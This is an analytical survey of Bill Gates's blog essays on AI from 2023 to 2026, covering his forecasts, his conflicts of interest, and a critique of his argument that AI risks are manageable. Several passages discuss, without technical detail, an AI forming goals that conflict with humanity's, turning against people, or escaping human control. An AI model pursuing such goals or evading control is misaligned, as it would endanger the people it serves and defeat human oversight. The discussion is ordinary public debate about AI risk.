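# Gates Notes on artificial intelligence: Bill Gates's essays from 2023 to 2026

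## Gates Notes, its author and its readers

Gates Notes is the personal blog of Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft in 1975 and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mainly on health, poverty and education. He has published on the blog since January 2010 and has written regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2023. In 2023 he wrote that AI could help the world's poorest people most, if governments and philanthropists made sure it did, and that its risks were manageable. But by August 2026 he was warning that the world had no plan for AI, and on 4 December 2026 he asked the US Congress to regulate it.

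### The blog and its AI essays

Gates's internal memos set Microsoft's direction when he ran the company, and Mintz (2010), in *Bill Gates brings far-ranging musings to the Web*, introduced his new site as a place where he would think in public. The first posts included a warm review of the book *SuperFreakonomics* and an assessment of the international response to the H1N1 flu pandemic, in which he thought the world had been lucky, given that it was almost completely unprepared. In an explanation that Xconomy's *Bill Gates, Opening Up to World of Social Media* reproduced in full, Gates said people kept asking what he had been working on since he left his full-time job. He took a lot of notes while learning from experts and already emailed them to people, so he thought he might as well put them on a website.

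Gates's annual letters are older than the blog. Manzo (2010), in *Bill Gates Promotes E-Learning*, called the January 2010 letter his second. Two of its twelve pages dealt with online learning and the quality of teachers, so Gates's hopes for teaching by computer date from long before the current interest in AI tutors.

The site now carries essays, the annual letters, podcasts and many book reviews, and readers can sign up for a newsletter. Gates sorts his work there under five headings. Four are causes he has backed for years: saving lives, clean energy, education and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The fifth is "Make AI work for everyone". He filed his August 2026 essay under AI, health and education, and the December letter to Congress under AI alone.

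His main pieces on AI are these:

- 21 March 2023, *The Age of AI has Begun*: what AI could do for health and education, above all for the poor.
- 11 July 2023, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*: deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people), job losses and other dangers, and why he thought people could cope with them.
- 9 November 2023, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*: a forecast about AI agents, meaning software that takes a request in ordinary language and carries out tasks across several programs, using what it knows about the user.
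- 9 January 2026, the annual letter: broadly hopeful, with warnings about jobs and about AI in the hands of people who want to do harm.
- 26 August 2026, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*: a warning of nearly 6,000 words that nobody is preparing for the change.
- 4 December 2026, *My open letter to Congress about AI*: seven steps for the first hundred days of the new Congress.

### What Gates said about AI before 2023

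Gates had been talking about AI long before the first of these essays. He wrote about software agents in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, as he reminded readers in November 2023.

His best-known early remark dates from January 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. He expected machines to take over many jobs before they became superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He added that he agreed with Elon Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

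He sounded calmer two years later. In February 2017 he proposed taxing robots that take people's jobs. That September, in a joint interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, he said he disagreed with Musk. He thought the "control problem", the question of how people can stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves, was not imminent and was no reason to panic, but should not be ignored. At Stanford University in 2019 he compared AI with nuclear technology, which had produced both power stations and bombs.

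Gates had worried about superintelligence and discussed the idea of taxing machines before 2026, but by then he saw the danger from superintelligence as closer. In 2015 he had put it decades away, and his remarks from 2017 would have left a reader thinking there was plenty of time.

### His ties to OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

Gates has closely followed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he had been meeting its team since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train a model to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for college credit. This was a practical version of a milestone he had once named on Reddit, a computer that could read a textbook and then pass a test on it. He expected this to take two or three years, but within months he watched OpenAI's model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right.

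That evening's demonstration was one of two that Gates called revolutionary in March 2023. The other was his first sight, in 1980, of a graphical user interface, the windows and icons through which most people now use a computer. By 2026 he had added a third, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He told *The New York Times*, in an interview also published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), that the tool had shocked him that year because programming is the subject he knows best and it was now, in a meaningful sense, better at it than he was.

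His access to these companies both helps and limits him as a source. Gates saw GPT-4 about half a year before the public did, and he has the technical background to judge it. But he saw it as a guest of honour, in a demonstration its makers had prepared for him on a task he had chosen. Someone who first used the model later and ran into its mistakes might have written a different essay.

Gates's oldest tie is to Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, while he was still on Microsoft's board. He left the board in 2020. The foundation announced a partnership with Anthropic in May 2026, under the title *Making AI work for more people*, and has given AI grants of up to $100,000 each to nearly 50 projects in global health and development. These arrangements are charitable and earn Gates nothing, but they mean that the foundation relies on companies whose products he writes about.

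### Money, and the objection that follows from it

Gates's best-documented personal investment in AI is in Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence". In June 2023 Inflection AI (2023) announced that it had raised $1.3 billion in a round whose leaders included Gates, Microsoft, the chip maker NVIDIA, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The company did not disclose how much Gates invested.

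Five months later, Gates published his forecast that personal agents would overturn the software industry. The next day VentureBeat, a technology news site, pointed out that he had not mentioned this investment. The omission looks worse because he had told an investors' event that May, "Whoever wins the personal agent, that's the big thing". Around the same time, he had said he was impressed with a couple of start-ups, including Inflection, and gave even odds on whether the winner would be a start-up or one of the big companies. So when he presented his forecast to a very large public in November, he owned part of a company trying to build a personal agent.

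Gates had not hidden his stake in Inflection, since his name was in the company's press release. But most readers of a personal blog do not look up press releases, and one sentence would have told them about it. The interest did not last long in that form, because Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff in March 2024.

His Microsoft shares are probably worth far more, but his holding is poorly documented. The foundation's trust, whose holdings are separate from his own, has sold all its Microsoft stock. According to GeekWire's *Gates Foundation ends an era, selling off all remaining Microsoft stock*, it sold its last 7.7 million shares, worth about $3.2 billion, and the sale did not reflect a loss of confidence in the company. Gates himself reportedly still holds about 103 million shares, but the source for that number, *Bill Gates Foundation closes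 Microsoft chapter*, is a short market report that gives no basis for it. A shareholder of that size who is not on the board has no general duty to publish his holding, so the figure may be years old. If it is roughly right, the shares would be worth about $43 billion at the price implied by the trust's sale, and Microsoft's value now depends a good deal on AI.

Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics, raised a subtler version of the objection the day after the August 2026 essay came out. In a quick list of reactions, *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*, Bryson (2026) remarked that Gates's assumption that developers will fix AI's errors "plays well with trying to prop up genAI valuations". On this view, even a frightening essay can help AI companies, because investors who hear that AI will soon do most jobs without mistakes have a reason to buy. She also thought Gates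 was right about crime, cybersecurity and children.

Gates answered the general charge in the August essay, writing that his views on AI "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself". AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) put that line under its headline. He conceded to *The New York Times* that his wealth and his past as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger, but said that he no longer has the profit incentives of someone running a company and has spent decades working on inequality through the foundation. He has also promised to give away virtually all his wealth over 20 years, which makes personal greed a rather weak explanation for his writing.

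This addresses Gates's motives, but VentureBeat had raised the question of disclosure. An author who intends to give away all his money can still have a duty to tell readers what he owns. Good motives also don't ensure good judgement, since someone who made a fortune from software and whose friends build AI may sincerely overrate the technology.

How much the objection should count depends on the year. In 2023 Gates's forecasts favored his investments, so readers had good reason to discount the forecasts a little. In 2026 he was asking for mandatory safety reviews and a token tax, which would tax AI use by the small units of text that models read and write. Both would cost Microsoft money, so self-interest explains little about why he wrote the 2026 pieces. Bryson's point still holds to some extent, because claims about what AI will soon do reach investors at once, while the taxes may never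 pass.

### Coverage, readers and influence

The essays get attention quickly. *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’* (Prakash, 2023) covered the first essay in *Fortune* on the day it appeared, and *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) did the same for the July essay in *TIME*. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) also linked to the first essay on his blog the day it appeared, noting that Gates wrote mostly from "the philanthropy angle". Within hours of the letter to Congress, Axios published *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) and *Newsweek* published *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026).

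Some outlets reprint texts from Gates Notes, so people who never visit the blog read them too. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, ran the whole March 2023 essay, and *Fortune* published the full 2026 annual letter on the day of its release as *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026). The Italian daily *Il Foglio* published long extracts from the August essay under the title *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*.

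Technical readers argue about the essays too. The essays drew small discussions on the programmers' news site Slashdot, with 57 comments on the July 2023 essay, under *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'*, and 109 on the August 2026 one, under *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*. Commenters on an online forum used by AI safety researchers also discussed the March 2023 essay. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and later became known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress.

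There appears to be no reliable public figure for the blog's own readership. The closest is the subscriber count for the edition Gates publishes on LinkedIn, which was 6.4 million in July 2026 according to Reletter's *How to See How Many Subscribers a Newsletter Has*. Reletter, which sells newsletter data, cautions that LinkedIn counts everyone who ever tapped "subscribe" on a prompt, whether or not they have opened an issue since. The number of people who read a given essay there could be a small fraction of 6.4 million.

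Press coverage is also an imperfect measure, because Gates helps to produce it. He gave an interview to *The New York Times* the week before his 6,000-word August essay came out, and another at his office near Seattle for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), so both stories were ready on the day of publication. An unknown writer would not have received this coverage for the same essay.

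There is little evidence that the essays have changed policy. Gates does have access to politicians. In September 2023 he was one of the technology figures whom Senator Chuck Schumer brought to the Capitol for a closed meeting on AI, and in August 2026 he said he would raise the subject on every trip to Washington and with every world leader he met. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the August warning within days, as Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says Bill Gates Is Right About AI Posing 'Grave Threat'* (2026) reported, and urged Congress to stand up to "Big Tech oligarchs". But Sanders had been making that case for years, so his endorsement is weak evidence of Gates's influence. No law or regulation so far appears to have resulted from the essays. The letter to Congress is the first of them to make a list of specific requests to a particular legislature and set a deadline, and the members it addresses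 do not take their seats until January 2027.

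## The 2023 essays on agents, health and education

Gates had spent three years making forecasts about AI before he wrote to Congress. The main ones are in his essays of March and November 2023, and a letter that December added dates for how soon people would use AI. Some of those dates have passed, and others are in 2028 or later.

### The biology exam

Gates picked Advanced Placement biology because he thought the exam makes students think critically rather than just repeat facts. He also wanted the model to answer questions that OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. At the demonstration in September 2022, the model answered the multiple-choice questions and then six open-ended ones. An outside expert scored the test and gave it a 5, the highest mark. The group then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most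 people in the room would have given.

He ranked that evening with the 1980 demonstration of the graphical interface because of what the earlier one had led to. He and Charles Simonyi, the programmer who showed it to him, immediately began listing what people could do with a computer that was so easy to use, and their ideas helped set Microsoft's agenda for the next 15 years. Gates expected at least as much from the second demonstration. He also thought the technology would eventually make the graphical interface obsolete, because people would write requests in plain English, or in one of India's many languages, instead of pointing and clicking.

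The exam was better evidence of ability than of reliability. AP biology questions have been on the web for years, and OpenAI's model had probably been trained on many of them, so "not specifically trained" is a rather loose condition. A multiple-choice exam also gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so it rewards a model that guesses when it is unsure. The same tendency is a problem when a user asks which hotel to book.

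### Errors "largely fixed in less than two years"

Gates wrote in March 2023 that a model might recommend hotels that don't exist because it could not distinguish requests for fiction from requests for fact. He also wrote that models got math problems wrong because they were weak at abstract reasoning. He saw neither as a fundamental limitation and expected developers to have largely fixed both in less than two years, so by March 2025.

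Gates's prediction about math was about right. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 model could solve most of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI has since announced new results on the gaps between prime numbers alongside its GPT-6 Astra model.

Invented facts have remained a problem for longer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. In the first round, in November 2025, eight months after Gates's deadline, only four of the 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

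The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined to answer, not the share of all its statements that are false.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% and 11% for two Google models and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures one can work out roughly what three of the models did with every 100 questions:

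| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and also by far the most wrong ones. Someone who can check the answers might prefer it, but a nurse who has no time to check would be safer with a model that often declines to answer.

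Newer models do not always guess less. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published three weeks later. But the best net score rose from 13 to 54 in under a year, even though Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy. The remaining questions are hard, so these rates do not measure how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use.

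The problem of invented facts outlasted Gates's deadline, but he may have been right that it can be solved. In *Why I'm optimistic about the future of AI*, a December 2023 article for CNN, he disagreed with researchers who think hallucination is inherent to the technology. He wrote that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", but this time he gave no date. Google's 4% shows that a developer can eliminate most wrong guesses, at least if users accept a model that leaves half of the hard questions without a full answer. In his December 2026 letter to Congress, Gates wrote only that new models are making fewer mistakes.

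### Tutoring

Gates, who had long promoted computers in schools, admitted in March 2023 that they had so far had no meaningful effect on any measure of students' achievement. He thought AI would change that in five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033. The software would identify a student's interests, detect when attention slipped and give immediate feedback. Teachers would still be needed, because learning would continue to depend on their relationships with students.

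In his November essay, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, Gates explained why software tutors might reduce inequality. Few families can pay for a private tutor. If software could capture what makes a tutor effective, everyone could have one, and a child who liked Minecraft could use it to learn about the volume of shapes. He called Khanmigo, a text-based tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, the state of the art, and disclosed that he had long supported its founder's work.

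The most direct test of the idea compared AI with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the online math company Eedi reported a randomized trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students who got stuck could chat either with a human tutor or with Google's model, whose messages a human tutor checked before they were sent. The AI group did at least as well on every outcome. When students moved on to a new topic, those with AI help solved 66.2% of the problems, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

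This is encouraging, but the sample was small, the companies that make the products ran the trial, and a person supervised every message. The trial shows that a tutor with AI can match a tutor without it. That could make tutoring cheaper if one person can supervise many chats, but Gates was thinking of families who have no tutor at all.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria came closer to his purpose. In 2024, first-year senior secondary students in Edo State practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, guided by teachers, in a six-week after-school program. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students outside the program, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from more time with a teacher.

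It is too early to judge Gates's prediction of a revolution in how people teach and learn. Both trials were short, and *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which presents trials of Medly, an AI tutor that prepares 16-year-olds in England for science exams, describes the evidence on such products from ordinary school conditions as "comparatively sparse".

### Health care and the poorest countries

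Gates saw the worst inequality in health. Five million children under five were dying every year, nearly all of them in poor countries and from preventable causes such as malaria and diarrhea. He thought AI could take over paperwork and notes for health workers everywhere. It could also support health workers in places where people never see a doctor, for example with ultrasound machines that need little training to use, and tell patients there whether to seek treatment. Finally, it could speed up research by searching for weak points in pathogens, designing drugs that target them, and predicting side effects and doses.

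He gave no dates for any of this and expected clinics to adopt AI more slowly than offices would. He wrote that people would need evidence that it was "beneficial overall", even though it would make mistakes. He compared it with human doctors, who also make mistakes, and with having no care at all. This standard is sensible for a village without a doctor, but it could be used to excuse a poor product in a place that might otherwise have trained a nurse.

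A study in Kenya has produced evidence of roughly the kind Gates asked for. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely errors. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, they compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

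The tool improved decisions, but it is unclear whether it improved anyone's health. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Every patient in the study saw a trained clinician, so it did not test Gates's more ambitious claim, that AI advice is safe for people who have nobody else to ask.

The Gates Foundation is paying for attempts to find out. Gates (2023), in *The road ahead reaches a turning point in 2024*, his year-end letter, described five projects from its first round of AI grants:

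- In Ghana, Nana Kofi Quakyi's team was building a tool that helps health workers prescribe antibiotics without encouraging resistance.
- In India, the nonprofit ARMMAN was working on an assistant in English and Telugu for high-risk pregnancies, which adjusts to the user's experience.
- In South Africa, Sophie Pascoe's team was developing a chatbot that helps people judge their risk of HIV without having to discuss their sexual history with a nurse.
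- In Pakistan, Maryam Mustafa's team was making a voice app in Urdu for creating medical records, because people there often send voice notes instead of texts.
- In Kenya, a team was testing Somanasi, a tutor that follows the national curriculum.

Gates warned that some of these might fail and that there was a good chance none would be in wide use by 2025. He expected a technology boom "later this decade", so it is also too early to judge that forecast.

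The grants rest on an economic premise that Gates stated in March 2023: market forces would not naturally produce AI that helps the poorest, and the opposite was more likely. Governments and charities would therefore have to pay for it. Eight months later, he expected fierce competition to make agents very cheap, which seems to show faith in the market.

The two claims are compatible if the expensive part is adapting AI to poor countries. Competition has cut prices. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, matches the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. But a low price does not make a model good at Telugu or familiar with the diseases that a rural clinic sees, and people who live on a few dollars a day are not a market that pays for this work. In August 2026 Gates told GeekWire that the foundation was trying to get models to work as well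 in African languages as in English. The premise has held up well so far, since a charity still saw a need for this work after more than three years of intense competition.

### Agents in place of apps

The November 2023 essay was about everyone who uses a computer. Word or Google Docs can help you draft a business proposal, Gates wrote, but they can't also send an email, schedule a party and buy movie tickets. You have to know which app does what, and none of them knows much about you. He predicted that this would "change completely" in the next five years. People would tell a device what they wanted in everyday language, and one agent would do it. (He left out his own stake in a company building such an agent, as VentureBeat pointed out.)

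Software companies had offered assistants before, such as Microsoft's Clippy, the animated paper clip in Office, and users had mocked them. Gates considered Clippy only a "bot" because it worked inside one program, appeared when the user typed certain words or asked for help, and kept no memory from one use to the next. An agent would work across programs, make suggestions before anyone asked and improve as it learned the user's habits. If you were planning a trip, a bot could find hotels within your budget, while an agent would suggest a destination based on whether you like to return to the same places and book restaurants you would enjoy, though you would still make the final decisions.

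Gates therefore predicted that agents would be the next platform, as Windows and Android had been, and that people would create apps by describing them. Agents would replace search sites, many shopping sites, word processors and spreadsheets, merging businesses that were then separate. He thought no single company would dominate. He expected most people to pay for their agents, which would give companies a reason to serve the user rather than an advertiser.

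The five years end in November 2028, and some of Gates's description already fits. Programming is furthest along, as his shock at Claude Code suggests. The FrontierCode benchmark checks whether maintainers of real software projects would accept a model's changes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed on 51% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' October results. Gates also listed the lack of a standard protocol for agents to talk to each other as a technical obstacle. That obstacle has shrunk since Google published such a protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025.

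Memory is the main thing agents still lack. Gates wrote in 2023 that nobody knew what kind of database could store the details of a person's life and relationships and recall them quickly while protecting privacy. In August 2026 he told GeekWire that agents still needed persistent memory across contexts, and that AI did not yet know a user the way a human assistant does.

Developers have made progress on a narrower version of the problem. A model can work on only a limited amount of text at once, called its "context window". When the window filled up during a long programming job, older systems replaced the earlier work with a summary, which might leave out why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier ones. This helps it finish a job, but doesn't give it the kind of personal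 knowledge in Gates's examples, such as that your friend has just had surgery and might like flowers.

Gates himself still moves between apps. When he wants to understand sodium batteries at three in the morning, he asks Claude, gets ChatGPT to weigh in and acts as the go-between. In the same interview he again predicted that people would go to a personal agent instead of to applications, and added that one day they would not buy things themselves at all. Almost three years into his five-year forecast, he was still describing the end of apps as a future event. The forecast could still come true, but the remaining two years are a short time in which to replace the word processor.

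Better memory would also make the privacy questions harder, and Gates mostly left those open. He asked who owns the data you share with an agent, whether the police could use it as evidence against you and who chooses the agent's values. In March he had asked whether an insurance company could question your agent without your permission. An agent would also have to learn the discretion that a good human assistant already has. In one of Gates's examples, your agent works with a friend's agent to arrange a meeting, and it should not reveal that you are seeing other friends on Tuesday and don't want to include her.

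### How soon people would use AI

In his 2023 year-end letter, Gates admitted that he had planned to use AI that year to summarize the hundreds of pages he reads for the foundation's strategy reviews, but ended up preparing the way he always had. He still guessed that the general population of rich countries like the United States would reach "significant levels of AI use" in 18 to 24 months, between June and December 2025, and that African countries would reach a comparable level in about three years, around late 2026.

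He did not define "significant", so the first forecast is hard to prove wrong, but it looks right under most definitions. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share two years earlier.

The forecast for Africa looks too optimistic. Gates expected AI to reach poor countries with much less delay than earlier inventions had. But Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 14% in the "Global South", and that the gap had widened during the year. The Global South includes China, India and Brazil as well as Africa. These estimates are a year old and adoption has been fast, so newer figures could still support the forecast.

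## The July 2023 argument that AI's risks are manageable

Gates wrote *The risks of AI are real but manageable* between his forecasts of March and November 2023. He opened it with three worries: people could lose their jobs to machines, AI could affect the result of an election, and a future AI might decide it no longer needed humans and try to get rid of them. He called these fair questions but thought people could manage the risks because they had controlled the dangers of major inventions before.

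His main example was the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licenses and drunk-driving laws instead of a ban. He compared the present state of AI to "those uncertain times before speed limits and seat belts". Set out in steps, this argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Earlier inventions, such as cars and personal computers, brought new dangers.
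2. Societies adapted, largely by making rules, and ended up better off.
3. Many of AI's dangers resemble the earlier ones.
4. AI can help to solve many of the problems it causes.
5. So people can probably manage AI's risks, if they move fast.

Gates was fairly cautious in concluding that AI's risks are manageable. He wrote that no one has all the answers and that there were "more reasons than not" to be optimistic.

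### Five risks and their remedies

Gates began with deepfakes. People have always spread lies, but AI lets almost anyone fake a voice or a video. He imagined a parent getting a message in their child's voice that demands $1,000 within ten minutes. He also imagined a fake video of a candidate robbing a bank, which goes viral on the morning of a close election. He was "guardedly optimistic" because people could learn to distrust fake videos, as most email users had learned to distrust the "Nigerian prince" who promises a fortune, and because AI could also help detect fakes. Intel had built a detector, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, was working on the problem. He expected forgers and detectors to keep outdoing each other, and he did not expect a perfect solution.

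He expected a similar contest over cyberattacks. Hackers find flaws in software by trying one possible weakness after another, which takes time. AI would help them write better code and personalize fraudulent emails with public information about someone's job and friends. Gates proposed that security teams use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. He also worried that governments would race to build AI cyberweapons, which would leave everyone worse off.

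Gates thought AI would affect jobs as much as the PC did but less than the Industrial Revolution. Word processors had changed office work without abolishing it. He wanted governments and businesses to retrain workers and avoid the kind of disruption that followed the decline of American manufacturing. That example is awkward for him because, by his own account, the United States handled this fairly recent change badly.

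Gates gave a historical precedent for every risk on his list except bias and hallucination. A model learns patterns from text, so if the text mostly mentions male doctors, the model will default to describing doctors as men. Gates hoped developers could build human values and higher-level reasoning into models so that they could correct for bias, as a person can after noticing a prejudice. Until then, users would have to check the output.

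Finally, teachers feared that students would let AI write their essays. Gates recalled the arrival of electronic calculators, when some math teachers worried that students would stop learning basic arithmetic and others focused on the thinking behind it. He quoted Cherie Shields, an English teacher whose students used ChatGPT for outlines and feedback, and suggested that classes could fact-check articles written by AI.

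Henshall, reporting on the essay for *TIME*, noted that Gates did not discuss the lawsuits by authors whose books AI companies had used for training, or the working conditions of people who had helped build AI systems, such as contract workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour on a project for OpenAI.

### Rules, but no pause

Gates wanted governments to build expertise in AI so they could write informed laws. He wanted those laws to specify which deepfakes are legal and how to label them. He also thought customers should always know when they are dealing with an AI. He suggested that governments consider a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He thought the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, despite their faults, had prevented all-out nuclear war.

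But he opposed a pause. In March 2023, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others had called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In early April, Gates asked in a Reuters interview who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, and why they should (also published by Citizen Digital as *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*). A month later, he told ABC that if you pause only the "good guys", you are probably hurting yourself (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*). In the July essay, he added that cybercriminals would not stop making new tools.

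The point about criminals is weaker than it looks. The signers wanted to pause the development of models more powerful than GPT-4, which only a few rich companies could afford to train. Criminals mostly use models that other people have trained, so a pause would have delayed their best tools along with everyone else's. Rival governments are a better example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, opposed a moratorium because he thought people in China would carry on if Americans stopped, and that it would be very hard to verify who had stopped.

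Hinton's reason is also a problem for Gates's global agency. Hinton wanted international rules and compared them to the nuclear treaties, but he warned that rivals can develop AI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons. If inspectors can't detect a forbidden training run, they can't do for AI what the atomic agency does for uranium. Gates doubted that every country would agree to a pause, but he did not explain why they would agree to inspections. Perhaps such an agency could start with shared standards and accident reports, which require less trust.

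### Loss of control and the extinction statement

Gates limited the July essay to risks that were "already present or soon will be". He set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can learn any subject or task. He thought it might be a decade or a century away. He asked what would happen if such an AI formed goals that conflicted with humanity's, and whether people should build it at all, but he did not pursue these questions because he did not want them to distract from the immediate ones.

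In March, Gates had written that a machine could possibly decide that humans were a threat, or stop caring about them, but that this problem was "no more urgent today" than before the advances of the previous months. He thought those advances had not brought AGI substantially closer, and AI still could not control the physical world or set its own goals. But he expected the question to become more pressing with time.

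Between the two essays, Gates signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists him under Gates Ventures, his private office. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". It came out on 30 May, six weeks before the July essay, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center, a nonprofit, wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it had verified signatories by email or personal contact.

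Gates did not strictly contradict himself, because a danger can be no more urgent than it was last year and still deserve as much effort as pandemics do. But he did not mention the statement in July, and his opening is hard to reconcile with the limits he set later. He included an AI that wants to get rid of humans among the worries people could deal with, then gave no argument about it. Someone who read only the title and the first page would have thought he had considered this risk and found it manageable.

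### Does past success carry over to AI?

The car is a less comforting precedent than Gates made it sound, because societies learned to live with cars slowly, through a great many deaths. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T, and more than a million people still die on the world's roads every year.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar objection on a larger scale that September. He granted that people had also warned about steam engines and airplanes, and that things had turned out all right in the end. But for AI, he said, "in the end is not good enough", as Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that industrial societies had needed a century or more of failed experiments, including European imperialism, communism and Nazism, and that humanity might not survive another round. His figure of billions of deaths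 from these experiments is far too high, but his point does not depend on it.

AI may also leave less time to learn from mistakes. In March, Gates had predicted that innovations in AI would come much faster than those that followed the microprocessor. He also noted that signals in the brain travel at 1/100,000th the speed of signals in a chip. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar comparison. *AI #21*, a roundup of AI news (Mowshowitz, 2023), quoted his forecast that within a decade AI would be at least 100 times faster than people, and perhaps a million times, and would see them as more like plants than animals. Critch wanted internationally enforced "speed limits" on AI. He also argued from precedent that extinction is the normal outcome, since about 99.9% of all species have died out.

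I would give that figure little weight, since very few of those species died out because they met a faster mind, and chip speed is a poor guide to how fast a mind thinks. But Critch and Gates drew opposite conclusions from history partly because they picked different cases. Gates picked inventions that do nothing unless people operate them, and an AI with its own goals would not need an operator.

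Past success may also be a poor guide if machines replace thinking. When machines took over farm and factory work, many people moved into jobs that depended on their minds. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei shares Gates's belief that people can prevail, but he thinks AI differs from earlier shocks to employment in speed and breadth. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei argues that moving to physical work would at best delay the problem, because AI also speeds up robotics.

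Amodei has also made the hopeful case, arguing in May 2026 that greater efficiency can create more demand for work, and that when AI does most of a job, the part only people can do limits how much gets done. But Fortune (2026) noted his caveat that AI is moving faster than past technologies, so the new work may come too late for people who have already lost their jobs. Gates reassured readers in 2023 that society would always need people to teach, care for patients and support the elderly. He may be right, but he also had his highest hopes for AI in teaching and health care.

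The argument is weakest for harm that nobody can undo. Drivers break speed limits every day, but the limits still save lives, and labels on AI-made content could work the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, at first thought a labeling law would be pointless without draconian control of home computers. He conceded that such a law might still help after Congressman Dan Crenshaw pointed out that the authorities cannot fully enforce many laws. Mowshowitz added that labels can help even if some people ignore them, while a rule against training a model that could kill everyone would have to be enforced.

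Partial success is useful against most of Gates's five risks. Bioterrorism is different because a single engineered pandemic could kill millions. Gates gave it part of one sentence, in his discussion of hacking, and said only that efforts to stop bioterrorists must continue. This is odd for someone who in 2010 had called the world unprepared for H1N1 flu. Ten years later the world was badly prepared for COVID-19 too, so "we've done it before" poorly describes the record on pandemics.

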